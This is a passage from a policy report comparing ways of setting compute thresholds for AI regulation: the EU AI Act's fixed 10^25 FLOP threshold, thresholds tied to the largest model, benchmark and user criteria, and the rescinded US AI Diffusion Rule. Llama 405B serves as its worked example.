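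That is a short record, though. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their ranges, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years. Their ranges also don't account for the models missing from Epoch's database, which covers only notable ones. This makes the medians more likely to be too low than too high, especially as 10^25 falls further behind the largest runs. But the forecast assumes that developers will keep spreading compute across models as they did up to 2023. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 outperformed the 405B with pre-training runs below 10^25, and if more companies work that way, fewer models will cross the threshold than the trend implies.

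Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, starting from investment in the largest training run, and reached similar numbers for 2026 and 2027. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528. Both forecasts draw on Epoch's database, so a gap in the data would affect both.

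The number of models above the threshold matters less to the AI Office than the number that need attention. The office had 38 people working on AI safety in August 2026. The median forecast works out to two models above 10^25 for each of them at the end of that year, and more than four in 2028. But one company often has several models above the threshold and can reuse much of its safety work across them. The cumulative counts also include private models that companies have since retired, though open models such as the 405B stay in circulation.

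### Raising the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 in its guidelines of July 2025, and the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change Article 51.

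Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 by the end of 2028. To keep the total at about 25, the Commission would therefore have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years. A single increase to 10^26 would work only temporarily, because 81 models would be above that threshold by the end of 2028, about as many as the forecast puts above 10^25 by the end of 2026.

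If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, it would match the American state laws, and the 405B would be below all of them. If the change took effect before August 2027, Meta would probably never have to evaluate the 405B or report incidents under Article 55. Meta would still have to provide the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, because the model's licence is not open enough for the exemption.

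With a smaller increase, whether the 405B is above the threshold could depend on the counting method, unlike at 10^25. If the Commission raised the threshold to 4×10^25, Meta's published figure of 3.8×10^25 would be below it, but the cumulative total would be at or above it, depending on whether the count includes attention.

There is also a case for lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that the same number of operations can mean more risk as algorithms improve. They see stronger grounds for raising it if models above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper chips bring many small developers under rules that burden them. They say the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks. A threshold of 5×10^24 would cover the Llama 70B models and GLM-5, but not DeepSeek-V3.

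### A threshold tied to the largest model

Regulators could instead set the threshold relative to the largest model trained so far. In Kumar and Manning's version, a regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and apply extra rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. Their median forecast is that this would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, although the range is 6 to 35.

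In July 2024 the largest model on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would have been 5×10^24, half the EU threshold. It would have covered both the 405B and the 70B, whereas the EU threshold covers only the 405B.

Seven months later, Grok 3 would have raised the threshold to 4.6×10^25, and a new model with the 405B's compute would have fallen narrowly below it. But if Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is 15% too high, the threshold would have been 3.9×10^25, which is less than the 405B's cumulative compute. xAI has not published a figure that would settle the question.

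A regulator that received compute figures from every provider could calculate a relative threshold more accurately than Epoch can. But Meta still would not have known which rules would apply to the 405B when it set its compute budget, because that would have depended on the size of its competitors' models. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone by training a very large model, even a wasteful one.

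Ranking models by training compute would make the threshold less dependent on a single company. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The 405B qualified in July 2024, when only Gemini 1.0 Ultra had a clearly higher compute estimate.

### Benchmarks and users

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users, to catch the most widely used. The AI Act already allows for both, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

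A benchmark criterion would have covered the 405B at its release but very probably would not cover it now, because the model has fallen so far in Epoch's index. A criterion based on users would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download.

A provider can also contest the classification of a single model, but that would be a poor way to keep the class current because officials would have to review each model separately, and there may soon be more than a hundred.

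### The US export-control rule of January 2025

The US government once wrote a moving threshold into a regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restricted exports of AI chips and, for the first time, of model weights. From May 2025, companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The bureau would normally have refused these licences, except for a group of allied countries, and companies based there could have used an exemption.

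Executive Order 14110 did not explain its choice of 10^26, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for using that threshold in its controls on model weights. Weights of models below it were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, at 10^26, to make weapons and cyberattacks significantly easier for malicious users. The 405B fits the first reason well, since anyone had been able to download it for six months, but the bureau did not name it in the control or in its explanation.

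The rule did not control published weights. The bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

The compute threshold for closed models would have risen as the best open model improved. A closed model would have been exempt if it had used less compute than a developer would need to match the most advanced open model on a set of common benchmarks. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than an open one they could download for free. Because the comparison was based on capability, an open model that used a very large amount of compute but scored poorly would not have raised the threshold.

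The required compute was to be calculated from the most efficient published training methods. In January 2025 this would not have raised the threshold, because matching the 405B took at most 3.8×10^25 operations, and DeepSeek had just described training a stronger open model with about 3.3×10^24. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26 until an open model appeared that could not be matched with fewer operations. To give companies certainty, the bureau added that the required compute should not fall as algorithms improved, so the threshold could rise but not fall.

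The rule was also stricter about distillation than the EU. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished text generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that text. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to count the compute used to train it. A company that distilled a new model from GPT-4o would have had to add all of GPT-4o's training compute, but one that used the 405B would not have had to add Meta's 3.8×10^25 operations, because the 405B's weights were public.

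Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, and *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AI law database AGORA, now lists it as defunct.

### Certainty or accuracy

The table shows how each approach would treat the 405B. The last column assumes that regulators apply the test again to existing models.

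| Approach | At release, July 2024 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| Fixed at 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| A tenth of the largest model's compute | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Among the ten largest models | Covered | Almost certainly not covered |
| Near the top on benchmarks | Covered | Not covered |

A fixed threshold is easy to plan for and easy to check. A developer can compare its planned training compute with a number in the law, and the regulator doesn't need to know anything about other companies' models. Heim and Koessler nonetheless want regulators to update the threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either raise their thresholds or cope with a large number of models. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could exclude some models, or hire more staff and reduce the requirements for less risky models.

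The strongest reason to leave the threshold alone is that old models don't become safer when more capable ones appear. Raising the threshold over time makes sense if what matters is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from models already available, as the export rule assumed. That view is convincing for model theft but less so for help with biological weapons, where a regulator would want to know that the freely available models are harmless before it stopped checking similar ones.

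Much of the uncertainty for developers could be avoided if thresholds only went up, and on a published schedule. A developer that plans around the current threshold would then never face a stricter one. If efficient training methods spread, the scheduled thresholds might rise too quickly, and the Commission would then have to designate capable models trained with little compute one at a time.

Another option is to keep 10^25 for notification, which takes a company little effort, and reserve the heavier duties for models above a higher threshold. Officials would still hear about a model like the 405B, but would not have to supervise it for as long as people use it. The Commission probably couldn't do this through a delegated act under Article 51(3), because the Act attaches both notification and the Article 55 duties to the same class of models. Parliament and the Council would have to amend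 the Act.
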